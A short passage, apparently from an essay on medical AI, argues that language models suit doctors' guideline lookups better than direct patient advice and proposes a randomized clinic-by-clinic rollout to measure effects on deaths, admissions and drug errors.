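The case for using models is strongest for looking up guidelines, where a doctor can check the source in minutes and would otherwise often rely on a hurried search or memory. It is much weaker for advice that goes straight to patients, who can't easily tell when a warning is missing. For the uses in between, hospitals could introduce a tool in some clinics before others, in random order, and compare deaths, admissions and serious drug errors between clinics that have the tool and those still waiting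 for it. This would test whether better answers lead to better care without delaying the tool's use everywhere.
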